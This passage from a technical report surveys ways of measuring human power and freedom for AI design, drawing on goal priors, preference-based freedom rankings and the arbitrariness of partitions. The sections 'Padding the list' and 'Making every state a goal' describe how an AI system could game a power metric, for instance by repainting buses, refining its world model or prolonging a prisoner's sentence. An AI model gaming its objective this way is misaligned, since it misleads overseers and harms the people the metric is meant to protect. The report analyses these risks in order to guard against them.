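Chen and colleagues examined income separately and found that rich and poor households spread their spending over similarly diverse products, but that income partly predicted which products they bought. If people are not responsible for their incomes, this predictability reduces their freedom. For two-person households, Chen and colleagues put the reduction at about two thirds of the rise over the whole period.

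A designer can correct for the size of budgets by calculating each household's spending shares and averaging them across households. In the sailing example, this reduces sailing's weight from 0.5 to 0.1. This correction does not reveal what the poorer households would do with more money. They may want to sail too, but their purchases would not show it.

### Predictable text as a guide

People's behaviour can also guide an AI system without a written list of goals. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained programming assistants to write only the parts of a program that a language model can easily predict. The work builds on *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* and addresses a common complaint that such assistants write long blocks of code based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants.

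The method, called Empower, starts with a finished program and cuts it at a random point. From the part before the cut, a language model estimates the probability of the original continuation at each possible length. The assistant then learns to suggest the longest piece of that continuation whose probability stays above a threshold $2^{-\eta}$. If the next four words or symbols have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the first three together have a probability of 0.81, and all four have a probability of 0.41. With $\eta = 0.32$, the threshold is about 0.80, so the assistant learns to write the first three and stop before the fourth, where the programmer might choose something else.

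Ellis and colleagues justify this with a quantity called effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between what a person writes next and the text that comes later. Like Rommeswinkel's measure, it takes people's actual behaviour as given instead of maximising over it. It cannot exceed the entropy of the person's next step, so a predictable step has little influence, and the assistant can take it over without reducing the person's influence much. But an unpredictable step may also have little influence. For example, a variable's name may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does.

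The goal prior is implicit in the language model's predictions. The model treats a continuation as obvious if it resembles what people usually write, so someone with an unusual aim may get suggestions for a more common one. The link to people was even weaker in these experiments because the programs used for training were attempts by Gemma, a Google language model, at 4,138 competition problems.

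Ellis and colleagues tested the assistants on 554 further problems, with Gemma as a simulated programmer. The smallest assistant, when trained with Empower, more than doubled the rate of correct solutions compared with the best alternative. They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people, who each tried one of two programming problems with two assistants. One assistant used Empower with a looser threshold of about 0.06, and the other was an untrained model limited to short suggestions.

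| Result | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |

These results suggest that people like an assistant that leaves decisions to them, but they may have preferred it partly because its interruptions were fewer and shorter. The study also didn't measure how many different programs participants could have written with each assistant, which would have tested empowerment more directly.

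### Goals and mistakes

Inferring goals from behaviour requires an assumption about how well people pursue them. Suppose a woman always chooses tea over coffee. At least two explanations fit:

- She prefers tea and picks what she prefers.
- She prefers coffee and picks the opposite of what she prefers.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which says what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour. Define a reversed planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

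$$(-p)(-R) = p(R),$$

so a person with opposite wants and a reversed planner behaves in exactly the same way. For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed behaviour. Watching the person for longer does not help, because the result holds even for an observer who knows what they would do in every situation.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not help either. Reversing both the wants and the planner makes the description only a few bits longer. Saying that the woman wants nothing and takes tea automatically is also very short, since it requires little more than a description of what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic explanation is longer because it must detail people's many biases. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods.

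The town's residents could have the same problem. If they tended to pick what they valued least, with $\beta = -1$ instead of 1, the 60, 30 and 10 visits would imply weights of 0.11 for the pool, 0.22 for the library and 0.67 for the museum.

Nobody would believe this about a town, because we assume that people mostly succeed in choosing what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. They think people must share these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational, but we cannot learn them from observation alone. A noisy-choice model with positive $\beta$ includes one such assumption, which rules out the reversed explanation. With this model we would still mistake systematic errors for wants. For example, someone who keeps forgetting to cancel a gym membership appears to value it every month.

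A later approach, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, starts by assuming that people choose noisily, then adjusts the planner to fit their systematic errors. It can work only if people's behaviour is close enough to the starting assumption. Asking people which choices they regret would give further evidence, although their judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

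Habit and addiction raise the same difficulty. In Rommeswinkel's framework, if half of people smoke and half do not, and each decides freely, $F$ is 1 bit. If genes determine who smokes, the framework treats the choice as nature's, and $F$ falls to zero. Most habits lie in between, so someone has to judge how far they count as choices. A designer could, for example, give more weight to groceries that people order for the week than to sweets they grab at the till. This favors planned purchases over impulsive ones, and purchase records alone cannot justify that preference.

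### What people cannot choose

People can't choose options they don't have, so a prior based on their choices can hide the losses it should help to measure. Suppose the town closes its library. Under the original weights, a resident who could previously reach all three places now scores $\log_2 0.7$, or −0.51 bits. But if the designer estimates the weights again after the closure, six residents in seven go to the pool and one in seven to the museum. The library gets no weight because nobody can visit it. The resident can reach every goal that still has weight, so the score returns to 0 bits.

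The same thing happens after every closure, so a town with one place to go scores as high as a town with three:

| Places open | $I_p$, original weights | $I_p$, re-estimated weights | Rommeswinkel's $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, library and museum | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1.30 bits |
| Pool and museum | −0.51 bits | 0 bits | 0.59 bits |
| Museum only | −3.32 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

$F$ registers both closures because it measures how varied people's outcomes are. But one of Rommeswinkel's axioms implies that adding or removing an action nobody takes never changes the ranking. He defends the axiom with the example of a passenger who could in theory have built her own vehicle. An analyst cannot list all such possibilities, and it would be odd if they affected the result. Yet the axiom also covers important options that people keep in reserve. If nobody has had to appeal against a certain kind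 of government decision, abolishing the right to appeal leaves $F$ unchanged.

A goal prior based on usage logs would quickly give less weight to goals that had become harder to pursue. If an AI company blocked questions about voting, users would probably stop asking them, and voting would have less weight in a prior based on the next month's log.

Keeping the weights from before the loss prevents this, as the table shows, but the weights then go out of date. Another solution is to correct for availability by comparing two options only where people could choose both. Suppose the town has closed its library and its residents now visit the pool and the museum in a ratio of 6 to 1. A neighbouring town has a pool and a library but no museum, and its residents visit them in a ratio of 2 to 1. Under the noisy-choice model, these ratios hold whatever other options are available, so the weights for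 the pool, library and museum must be in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. Normalising them gives the original prior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The correction assumes that people in both towns want similar things. Without that assumption, we can't infer anything about the library from choices in the first town. The correction also assumes that a new option draws people from all the existing ones in proportion to their popularity. If a second, identical pool opened in the original town, the model would predict that 75 per cent of residents would swim, up from 60. In reality, the same swimmers would probably divide themselves between the two pools.

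An option also has to be safe to count as available. Few Black passengers on the Montgomery buses refused to give up their seats, but the threat of arrest explains this at least as well as their preferences do. A designer could instead look at white passengers, who could keep their seats without punishment. If nearly all of them stayed seated, the designer could reasonably infer that most Black passengers wanted to sit too.

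No such comparison exists for an option that is closed to everyone or not yet invented. To give such an option any weight, a designer has to ask people about it or set the weight without data.

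## Using a range of priors instead of one

A designer who finds no single prior acceptable can admit several and rely only on comparisons that come out the same under all of them. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of admitted priors, situation $s$ gives a person at least as much power as $s'$ when

$$I_p(s) \ge I_p(s') \quad \text{for every } p \in \mathcal{P}.$$

In the switchboard world, opening the rooms scores higher once the four rooms hold about a third of the total weight. A designer who is sure only that the rooms should get between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight can therefore choose to open them. If the range starts at 20 per cent, opening the rooms scores higher under some priors and lower under others, so the comparison is undecided. Checking a range takes little work because the sum inside the logarithm is linear in the weights. If an option scores higher under two priors, it also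 scores higher under every mixture of them.

### Agreement among preferences

Economists developed this approach for menus, using preferences instead of goal priors. Foster supposes that a person has to compare menus before knowing which of several preferences they will have when they choose. Menu $A$ offers at least as much effective freedom as menu $B$ if, under every one of these preferences, the best option on $A$ is at least as good as the best option on $B$. Menu $A$ offers more if its best option is also strictly better under at least one of them.

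Suppose a woman will take a holiday by the sea, in the mountains or in a city, and the designer considers two preferences possible. One ranks the sea first, then the city, then the mountains, and the other reverses that order. The menu {sea, mountains} offers more effective freedom than {city}, although the two share no option, because she does better with it whichever preference she has. Adding the city to {sea, mountains} changes nothing, since she would never pick it. But {sea} and {city} can't be ranked against each other, because the two preferences disagree about which is better.

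Measuring effective freedom addresses Sen's complaint that counting options treats three dreadful ones like three splendid ones. The splendid options offer more effective freedom if every admitted preference ranks them higher. But effective freedom then measures welfare as well as freedom, because a person forced to take a splendid option has more of it than a person forced to take a dreadful one.

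The ranking also assumes that the woman learns her preference before she chooses. If she has to book earlier, {sea, mountains} no longer clearly beats {city}, because either booking could turn out worse than the city. Foster reports that Sen proposed a stricter test for such cases, which requires $A$ to contain one option that every admitted preference ranks at least as high as every option in $B$. Attainment capability uses Foster's timing, in which the preference is known before the choice, because it is the chance of success for someone who already pursues the goal.

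### From the best option to a count

Foster also extends effective freedom to a ranking of all menus. A menu's effective opportunity set contains every option that the menu can match or better under every admitted preference. For {sea, mountains}, the set contains all three holidays, because neither preference ranks the city first. For {sea, city}, it contains only the sea and the city, because the second preference ranks the mountains above both. Menus are ranked by the number of options in these sets, here 3 and 2. This ranking never contradicts effective freedom, and it also ranks the pairs that effective freedom leaves open.

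The two rankings depend on how many preferences the designer admits. With a single preference, a menu's effective opportunity set contains everything no better than the menu's best option, so both rankings depend only on that option. If the woman is certain to prefer the sea, {sea} scores 3, the same as the full menu.

If all possible orderings are allowed, any option missing from a menu comes first in at least one of them, and no option on the menu ranks as high in that ordering. The effective opportunity set is therefore just the menu itself. One menu then offers at least as much effective freedom as another only if it contains every option on the other (set inclusion), and the completed ranking becomes Pattanaik and Xu's count of options.

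| Admitted preferences | Effective freedom | Completed ranking | Undecided pairs before completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Best option only | Best option only | 0 of 21 |
| The two in the example | Partial agreement | Size of effective opportunity set | 6 of 21 |
| All six orderings | Set inclusion | Number of options | 9 of 21 |

Counting options and looking only at the best one are therefore two ends of the same scale, and where a designer falls on it depends on how much they claim to know about what people may want. Similarly, if a designer allows every goal prior, including those that put all the weight on one goal, one situation ranks at least as high as another only if no goal is harder to attain in the first than in the second.

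### Arrow's probabilities

Kenneth Arrow agreed in 1995 that freedom presupposes more than one possible preference, but he thought a usable concept of freedom had to rank every pair of menus. He therefore gave each preference $j$ a probability $p_j$ and a utility function $u_j$, and scored a menu by

$$U_p(A) = \sum_j p_j \max_{a \in A} u_j(a).$$

Sher's neutral judge uses the same kind of average with a symmetric distribution. In the holiday example, suppose first place is worth 3, second place 2 and third place 1, and the two preferences are equally likely. Each single holiday then scores 2, {sea, city} scores 2.5 and {sea, mountains} scores 3. Arrow's measure therefore ranks {sea} and {city} as equal, whereas effective freedom does not rank them against each other.

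If all six orderings are equally likely, each holiday comes first, second and third equally often, so any single holiday scores 2. The best option on a menu of two is the favourite in two thirds of the orderings and the second choice in the rest, so the menu scores about 2.67. The full menu scores 3. The score therefore depends only on the number of options, as it would if we simply counted them.

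This result requires all orderings to be equally likely and each place in an ordering to be worth the same whichever option takes it. If a holiday by the sea is worth 9 when it comes first, {sea} scores 4 and {city, mountains} still scores 2.67, even though all six orderings are still equally likely. Foster thinks the derivation shows how unrealistic the assumptions behind counting are.

Foster also shows that one menu offers at least as much effective freedom as another exactly when it scores at least as high on Arrow's measure under every possible set of probabilities. A designer can also consider a limited range of probabilities, rather than a single set or every possible set. If the preference for the sea has a probability between 60 and 90 per cent and the preference for the mountains has the rest, {sea} scores higher than {city} at every probability in that range.

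### Who decides what is reasonable

A designer who counts only the preferences a person actually has will miss some losses. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government closes every medical school, and Bob comes to prefer farming. His loss doesn't show up under his new preference alone, but it does if the designer also counts the preference for medicine.

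Jones and Sugden (1982), in *Evaluating choice*, and Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, therefore consider the preferences that a reasonable person might have. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, mention that the preferences considered could instead represent different points of view within one person, or be those of everyone in the person's society.

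Robert Sugden moved away from judging whether preferences are reasonable. In *The Metric of Opportunity*, Sugden (1998) considers potential preferences, those a person might come to have. In *Measuring Opportunity*, he adopts David Hume's view that reason cannot appraise desires, and adds that people often lack stable or consistent preferences. He would measure a person's opportunity to satisfy preferences in general. Judging whether preferences are possible, rather than whether they are reasonable, excludes far fewer of them. Someone might come to want any setting of the seven switches, so using potential preferences could bring back the problem of the useless board.

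Sugden later argued, in *Opportunity as mutual advantage* (2010), that measuring opportunity by the contents of a menu misses open-ended opportunities that liberals should value. A licence to trade, for instance, allows deals that nobody can list in advance. The same objection applies to a list of goals, however a designer weights them. Sugden proposes an approach that does not require anyone to specify the menu.

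Limiting the range to "reasonable" preferences also brings back the paternalism that equal weights were meant to prevent. An official who gives a minority religion a weight of 0.001 makes a ban on it look almost harmless. If the official can exclude every preference for that religion as unreasonable, the ban doesn't count as a loss at all. But if a preference for the religion is included, it can prevent one option from being ranked above another, however few people share it. Including it therefore protects a small religion better than weighting by popularity does.

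One way to reduce the official's discretion is to admit every preference that somebody in the society holds. This requires no view about which preferences are reasonable, but it leaves out wants that nobody has yet and lets in malicious ones. Costella describes another approach, proposed by Constanze Binder, that starts from each person's own values. One option ranks above another only if it ranks lower on none of the person's values, and the reasonable preferences are the complete orderings consistent with this. Costella objects that people may not know how the options rank on each of their values, and that an outsider would find this hard to elicit. Costella argues instead that a person's actual preferences are enough if the measure uses them to judge whether an option adds to the value of freedom for self-expression.

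A measure meant to detect disempowerment should include preferences even when it is doubtful that they belong, because wrongly excluding one can hide a loss of empowerment, while wrongly including one leaves some comparisons undecided. However, the measure may then settle very few comparisons.

### The price of agreement

If there are three options and every ordering of them is admitted, 9 of the 21 pairs of menus stay undecided. The undecided share rises to about 89 per cent with ten options and over 99 per cent with twenty. Similarly, a change that makes a thousand goals easier to reach may not count as an improvement if one admitted prior puts all its weight on a different goal. Even opening a road may stay undecided if "the road stayed shut" counts as a goal.

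Counting only options that a reasonable person might choose can settle more comparisons. Pattanaik and Xu (1998) characterise such a rule, which Puppe and Xu restate. An option counts towards its menu's score if at least one admitted preference ranks it best in that menu and at least one would rank it best if it were added to the other menu.

The rule can produce cycles. Suppose there are a good beach hotel, three shabby hotels on the same beach and two mountain huts, and the designer admits every ordering that ranks the good hotel above the shabby ones. The three shabby hotels beat the two huts by 3 to 2, and the huts beat the good hotel by 2 to 1. The good hotel beats the shabby ones by 1 to 0, because nobody would choose them if the good one were available. Puppe and Xu construct the same kind of cycle for a related rule, which counts the options that some admitted preference ranks best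 on the two menus combined. They prove that their rule is transitive only if a single ranking, with ties, could replace the whole set of admitted preferences. Transitivity is a stronger condition than the absence of cycles. It requires that if one menu ranks at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, then the first ranks at least as high as the third.

Foster's count avoids the cycle because each menu has a fixed score. The good hotel scores 4 because it is at least as good as itself and the three shabby hotels, while the shabby hotels together score 3 and the huts 2. However, each shabby hotel added to the list of possible options would raise the good hotel's score, even if the added hotel was unavailable.

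Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, offer an adjustable compromise between valuing only the best option and valuing the whole range. They describe each option by its level on several dimensions of welfare, such as health and mobility. A function $v$ gives the value of each combination of levels, and a second function $\phi$ sets how much combinations of different value count. A menu's score is

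$$\Phi(A) = \int_{A^{\mathcal{D}}} \phi\big(v(a)\big)\,da,$$

where $A^{\mathcal{D}}$ contains every combination that some option on the menu matches or betters on all dimensions.

Fayard and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with three menus and a person who values the sum of two dimensions. Menu A has one option, (10, 3). Menu B has eight options running from (1, 8) to (8, 1), each with a sum of 9. Menu C has (2, 10) and (5, 5). At one extreme, only the best option matters, while at the other, a person is free to reach a level of well-being only if the menu can match every combination of the two dimensions that gives that level. The last three rows of the table show the results of their compromise formula for the same menus.

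| Rule | Menu A | Menu B | Menu C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best option only | **13** | 9 | 12 |
| Every combination required | 3 | **7** | 5 |
| Compromise, $\phi(v) = 1$ | 30 | **36** | 35 |
| Compromise, $\phi(v) = v$ | 195 | 204 | **210** |
| Compromise, $\phi(v) = v^2$ | **1,540** | 1,302 | 1,476 |

Each menu ranks first under one version of the compromise. The formula always gives an answer, but that answer can depend on the designer's choice of $\phi$.

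### Preparing for the worst goal

A cautious designer could score each situation using the prior in the range that gives it the lowest score. Suppose the range gives the rooms in the switchboard world between 20 and 60 per cent of the weight. The live switches score lowest when the rooms get 60 per cent (−2.32 bits), and the open rooms score lowest when they get 20 per cent (−2.28 bits), so the open rooms win narrowly. If the range starts at 15 per cent instead, the open rooms' lowest score falls to −2.67 bits and they lose. The result therefore depends on the most extreme priors in the range, even if the designer finds them barely plausible. If the designer allows every prior, a situation's score depends only on its least attainable goal. Both policies leave at least one goal out of reach, so both score minus infinity.

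*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2022) connects worst-case goals with channel capacity. It studies agents that practise a variety of skills before anyone gives them a task. Their training maximises the mutual information between the skill an agent uses and the states it visits. The paper proves that the resulting skills do not include the best behaviour for every possible reward function, but that the average of these skills is the best starting point if an adversary then picks the reward, given a particular penalty for adapting.

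That cost has two parts: the reward the agent misses compared with the best it could achieve in that environment, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far its adapted behaviour departs from the starting point. The highest cost an adversary can impose on an agent with the best starting point equals the maximum mutual information. An agent that can turn a lamp on or off does best to start by doing each half the time, and adapting to either goal then costs at most one bit.

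The theorem does not show that greater capacity helps a person with an unknown goal. If the lamp is dead, capacity is zero and so is the worst-case cost, because the agent cannot miss a reward that was never achievable. The theorem describes how an agent should prepare within a given environment, so an AI system cannot use it to determine which environment would give a person more power. The result also depends on the chosen cost of adapting.

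### A prior that learns

An AI system can also narrow the range by watching people, as in the middle way that Heitzig and Potham sketch between an agent that purely empowers people and one that purely assists them. How fast the system learns and unlearns determines where it falls between the two. Heitzig and Potham do not specify an update rule, but a simple one would be

$$p_{t+1}(g) \propto p_t(g)^{1-\mu}\,\ell_t(g)^{\lambda},$$

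where $\ell_t(g)$ is the probability of what the person did on day $t$ if their goal was $g$, $\lambda$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ is the unlearning rate. With both rates at zero, equal weights stay equal. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 0$, the system updates by Bayes' rule, as an ordinary assistant would.

Take the woman who can travel to any of twenty towns but stays at home. Suppose she is twice as likely to spend a given day at home when she wants to be there as when she wants to be in any other town. The table shows how much power the system calculates she would lose if every road out of town closed.

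| Learning rate $\lambda$ | Unlearning rate $\mu$ | Loss after 10 days | Loss after 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.32 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 0.1 | 0 | 3.39 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 bits | Almost 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.53 bits | 2.52 bits |

Slow learning protects her freedom to leave only for a while, because evidence that she wants to stay keeps accumulating. Unlearning protects it for as long as she stays at home, since the system discounts old evidence as fast as it gathers new evidence. But forgetting this fast also makes the system a worse assistant, because it never becomes very confident that she wants to stay.

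Heitzig and Potham also mention a design that avoids this trade-off by separating the two tasks. The system would learn what a person wants and help them get it, but only through actions that do not lower people's power in the long run. If it measured power without using what it had learned, it could arrange grocery deliveries for the woman but could not help close the roads. A designer who was unsure how to weight the goals could apply the restriction under every admitted prior. With a wide range of priors, though, almost any action would lower power under at least one of them, so the system would be allowed to do very little.

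## What counts as one goal

Goals can be weighted equally only after someone has divided outcomes into goals. Suppose a woman can travel to work by train or by bus. With these as two equally weighted goals, she loses 1 bit of power if the train line closes or if the buses stop. But half the buses are red and half are blue, and she can board either kind. Listing three equally weighted goals instead (train, red bus and blue bus) doesn't change her journey, but she now loses $\log_2 \tfrac{3}{2}$, or about 0.58 bits, if the train line closes and $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, if the buses stop.

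This partition dependence can reverse decisions. Suppose the council can improve either the trains or the buses. If it improves the trains, she has a 0.9 chance of getting to work by train and a 0.6 chance by bus. If it improves the buses, the chances are 0.5 and 0.9. At $\zeta = 2$, the sum over the two-goal list is higher for improving the trains (1.17 against 1.06), but counting the bus colours separately makes it higher for improving the buses (1.87 against 1.53).

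The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought this was an obstacle to measuring freedom at all, because we can't count possible actions as we count apples.

Weights taken from behaviour can avoid the problem. If half of commuters take the train and a quarter take each colour of bus, the measured loss from closing the train line is 1 bit whether or not the list separates buses by colour, because the two colours' shares add up to the share for buses. Survey weights need not add up like this. The 2011 survey of Americans listed the family's well-being and the family's happiness separately, and a prior built from the survey's estimates gives both their full weight although they overlap. Rommeswinkel's measure of freedom also depends on the division, rising from 1 bit to 1.5 bits in the commuter example when the buses are separated by colour. In *Diversity*, a handbook chapter on measuring variety, Nehring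 and Puppe note that entropy measures of this kind are considerably arbitrary because they require a fixed partition.

Heitzig and Potham warn in an appendix to their 2026 paper that a goal set can distort the measure because "some goals are individuated in much more variations than others". Goals also differ in breadth. "Get to work" holds in many more states than "get to work on the 8.14 in a window seat", but each counts once under equal weights. Heitzig and Potham mention manipulation as well as honest error, since whoever writes the list can favour an outcome by describing it in more detail.

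### Making every state a goal

The appendix considers taking the list out of the designer's hands. If every state in the AI system's model of the world is a goal, the model determines the whole goal set. In a tree-shaped model, where only one path leads to each state, individual power then has a recursive formula:

$$2^{I(s)} = 1 + \gamma^{\zeta} \sum_{s'} q(s,s')^{\zeta}\, 2^{I(s')}.$$

Here $q(s,s')$ is the probability that a person who tries to move from $s$ to $s'$ succeeds. The 1 stands for the present state, which the person has already reached. The formula saves computing time because it removes the need to go through a separate list of goals. It also works when several paths lead to the same state, but each path then counts as a separate goal, so an office with two routes to it counts twice.

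This removes the designer's discretion over the list, but the score still depends on how finely the model describes the world. Without the discount for delay, the woman at home scores $\log_2(1+2)$, or 1.58 bits, if the model leaves out colour, and $\log_2(1+3)$, or 2 bits, if the model includes it. In the switchboard world, the formula gives 9.19 bits to the useless switches and 4 bits to the open rooms.

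Counting every state also gives people credit for merely having a future. In a tree-shaped model, each moment is a new state, and a prisoner who spends 100 time steps alone in a cell is certain to reach each one. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\zeta = 2$, the prisoner scores 3.36 bits, while someone who chooses freely among eight rooms, after which events end, scores 3.04. A free person with as long a future as the prisoner would score 6.23 bits, so choice still raises the score. But an AI system could also raise the prisoner's score by prolonging the sentence. This follows from Heitzig and Potham's formula, though they do not work out such a case.

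The problem with trivial distinctions remains if only final states count as goals. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who makes one choice, after which one of several outcomes follows. They prove that if each outcome is a goal, the person always picks the best action and $\zeta = 1$, individual power is at least as high as channel capacity:

$$\max_{p(a)} \mathrm{MI}(A;S') \;\le\; \log_2 \sum_{s'} \max_a \Pr(s' \mid a).$$

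To see why, we can divide each term of the sum on the right by the total, $Z$, to get a probability distribution $q$ over outcomes. No action makes any outcome more than $Z$ times as likely as it is under $q$, so an action's outcome carries at most $\log_2 Z$ bits measured against $q$. Mutual information uses the actual average distribution of outcomes instead of $q$, which never gives a larger figure. For the lamp that ends up in the wrong state one time in ten, capacity is 0.53 bits and individual power is 0.85 bits.

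Anything that gives a person high capacity therefore also gives them high individual power, even if the outcomes are pointless. For $\zeta$ above 1, Heitzig and Potham prove a similar bound on capacity minus a penalty for noise. When each action has only one possible result, the penalty is zero, and both measures equal the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes. The bound can fail for people who make mistakes, because individual power accounts for their mistakes. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar bounds hold for sequences of decisions.

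### Details people can't control

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham rejected single-state goals as "too specific" for complex environments and added that such a goal set would behave badly when someone refines the world model. They suggested sorting the final states into groups and making each group a goal, so that every course of events meets exactly one goal.

Recording the colour of buses made them count for more, but refining a model can also lower scores. Suppose the woman can spend Sunday in the park or at the cinema. With two goals, losing either lowers her score by 1 bit. Now suppose the model also records which of four equally likely kinds of weather she gets in the park, but not at the cinema. She has a one-in-four chance of achieving each park goal, so at $\zeta = 2$ the four together add $4 \times \tfrac{1}{16} = \tfrac{1}{4}$ to the sum, while the cinema still adds 1. Losing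 the park now lowers her score by 0.32 bits, and losing the cinema lowers it by 2.32.

No fixed weights correct for both effects. When someone splits a goal into $k$ variants and the person can choose the variant, each needs a weight of $1/k$ to keep the total the same. When chance decides the variant, each needs a weight of $k^{\zeta - 1}$. The two situations being compared may also differ precisely in whether people control a detail.

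Grouping the states avoids both effects, since "in the park, whatever the weather" is one goal that she can reach for certain. But the designer then has to judge which distinctions people care about, and here has decided that the weather doesn't matter. Someone who wants a picnic in the sun can't control the weather, and the grouped measure leaves that out. Making every state a goal avoids that judgment, but it means accepting whatever distinctions the model draws.

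### Padding the list

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI system maximising individual power can game the choice of goals. They leave the details and an architectural fix to a companion manuscript that does not seem to be public yet.

The bus example shows how such gaming could work if every distinguishable outcome counts as a goal. A system that runs the town's transport could close the train line, repaint the buses in four colours and raise the woman's measured power from 1 bit to 2. A system that helps to build its own world model could do the same without repainting the buses, by recording them in more detail. Heitzig and Potham describe a related danger in their 2026 paper, which is that how the world model is trained, how detailed it is and which goals are chosen could all produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, and so lead to wishful thinking about human power.

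Fixing a coarse list of goals before the system acts would prevent the paint trick, but it would also exclude genuinely new goals, which equal weights were supposed to cover. An independent body could add goals later, but it would again have to judge which ones belong on the list.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the amount an onlooker could learn about a person's goal "goal revelation". It could help an auditor find duplicate goals, because it cannot exceed the variety of behaviour that the goals produce. If a hundred goals lead to only two ways of behaving, the onlooker learns at most one bit. Suppose a list of a hundred goals contains "travel by train" once and "travel by bus" in 99 different wordings. A person who can do both has 6.64 bits of individual power, but an onlooker who considers all the goals equally likely would learn only 0.08 bits.

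A large gap between the two figures is a reason to inspect the list, though it doesn't prove that anyone has padded it. In the random environments that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated, at least two of the five goals had the same best action in about a third of situations. Noise also widens the gap. Goal revelation would not detect padding by paint color, because someone who wants a red bus behaves differently from someone who wants a blue one.

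### The distance to the nearest option

Philosophers and economists who study freedom of choice have looked for measures that give near-duplicates less credit. Gustafsson, whose insurance example appeared earlier, also developed a measure based on expected compromise. It supposes that someone draws an ideal option at random from everything possible, then asks how far the person would have to settle for something else. In symbols, a menu $M$ has the score

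$$D(M) = \sum_{x \in X} p(x) \min_{y \in M} d(x,y),$$

where $X$ contains all possible options, $p(x)$ is the chance of drawing $x$, and $d(x,y)$ is the dissimilarity between $x$ and $y$. A lower score means more freedom.

Suppose the train differs from either bus by 1, and the two buses differ from each other by 0.01. If each of the three is equally likely to be the ideal, a menu with the train and the red bus scores about 0.003. Adding the blue bus lowers the score to 0, so adding a bus that differs only in color barely increases measured freedom.

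Splitting the bus still matters when the ideal is drawn at random, however. A person with only the train scores 0.67, because two of the three possible ideals are buses, while a person with only the buses scores 0.33. If the bus were listed once, both would score 0.5. The probabilities $p(x)$ form a goal prior, and making them equal brings back partition dependence. If dissimilarities lie between 0 and 1, $1 - D(M)$ is Arrow's measure for a person who values each option by its closeness to the ideal.

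Someone also has to set the distances. An official may see two small churches as nearly identical, at a distance of 0.01, and conclude that closing one does little harm, while the churches' members may put the distance at 1. Gustafsson also describes a version that accounts for how valuable the options are, which someone would have to judge as well.

### Adding up features

In *A Theory of Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe (2002) measure the variety of a set of species by listing the features that matter, giving each a weight and adding up the weights of all features that at least one species in the set has. In their example, whales and rhinoceroses are both mammals and sharks are not. The value of a set with a whale and a shark equals the sum of the two species' separate values. For a whale and a rhinoceros, the set's value is lower than the sum by the weight of "being a mammal", because that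 feature counts only once.

The same idea works for menus. Treat a feature $A$ as the set of options that have it, with weight $\lambda_A$. The value of a menu is

$$v(M) = \sum_{A \,:\, A \cap M \neq \emptyset} \lambda_A.$$

If each feature is a goal and every option on the menu is certain, this is another form of the weighted score from the start of the report: $I_p = \log_2\big(v(M)/v(X)\big)$. Features can overlap, so "travel by bus" and "travel by red bus" can both be goals. Suppose travelling by train and travelling by bus each have a weight of 1, and each colour has a weight of 0.01. The table compares the woman's losses under these weights and under equal weights.

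| Weights | Loss if the train line closes | Loss if the buses stop |
|---|---|---|
| Train and bus, equal | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Train, red bus and blue bus, equal | 0.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Every possible feature of the three options, equal | 0.22 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Train and bus 1 each, colours 0.01 each | 0.99 bits | 1.01 bits |

The small weights on colour nearly remove the effect of splitting the bus. Allowing features is not enough by itself. The third row gives equal weight to all seven non-empty sets of the three options, including "red bus or train", and the buses still count for more than the train.

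So a menu's value depends on the weights, and people have to choose them. Nehring and Puppe's formula includes the features "deemed relevant". They show that any set of menu values of this form implies exactly one set of weights. A designer who scores menus this way has therefore weighted the features, whether or not anyone wrote the weights down.

In *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, Sher applies the approach to freedom, using features of transport such as being fast, comfortable, or both fast and inexpensive. The mathematics is the same whether the weights come from data on people's preferences or from a judgement about which abilities matter to freedom. If they come from such a judgement, a designer can count the freedom to criticise the government even for Ann, a woman in Sher's example who is too loyal ever to use it.

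The number of weights grows quickly, because $n$ options have $2^n - 1$ possible features, each with its own weight. Five yes-or-no respects produce 32 options, which have over four billion possible features. Nehring and Puppe explain that restricting features to sensible patterns keeps the task manageable. For example, "is a mammal and lives in the ocean" is a natural feature, but "is a mammal or lives in the ocean" is artificial. If every feature is a combination of requirements on the five respects, only 243 remain. If their weights also multiply across respects, the designer needs just 15 numbers. These restrictions are assumptions about what people could care about, and a mistaken one gives no weight to something they do care about.

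The distance and feature approaches can also disagree. Nehring and Puppe construct two sets of four objects with identical distances between their members, which we can turn into menus of flats that may have a garden, a lift, parking and a balcony:

- On the first menu, one flat has none of these, one has parking and a balcony, one has parking and a garden, and one has parking and a lift.
- The second menu replaces the flat with parking and a lift by one with a garden and a balcony.

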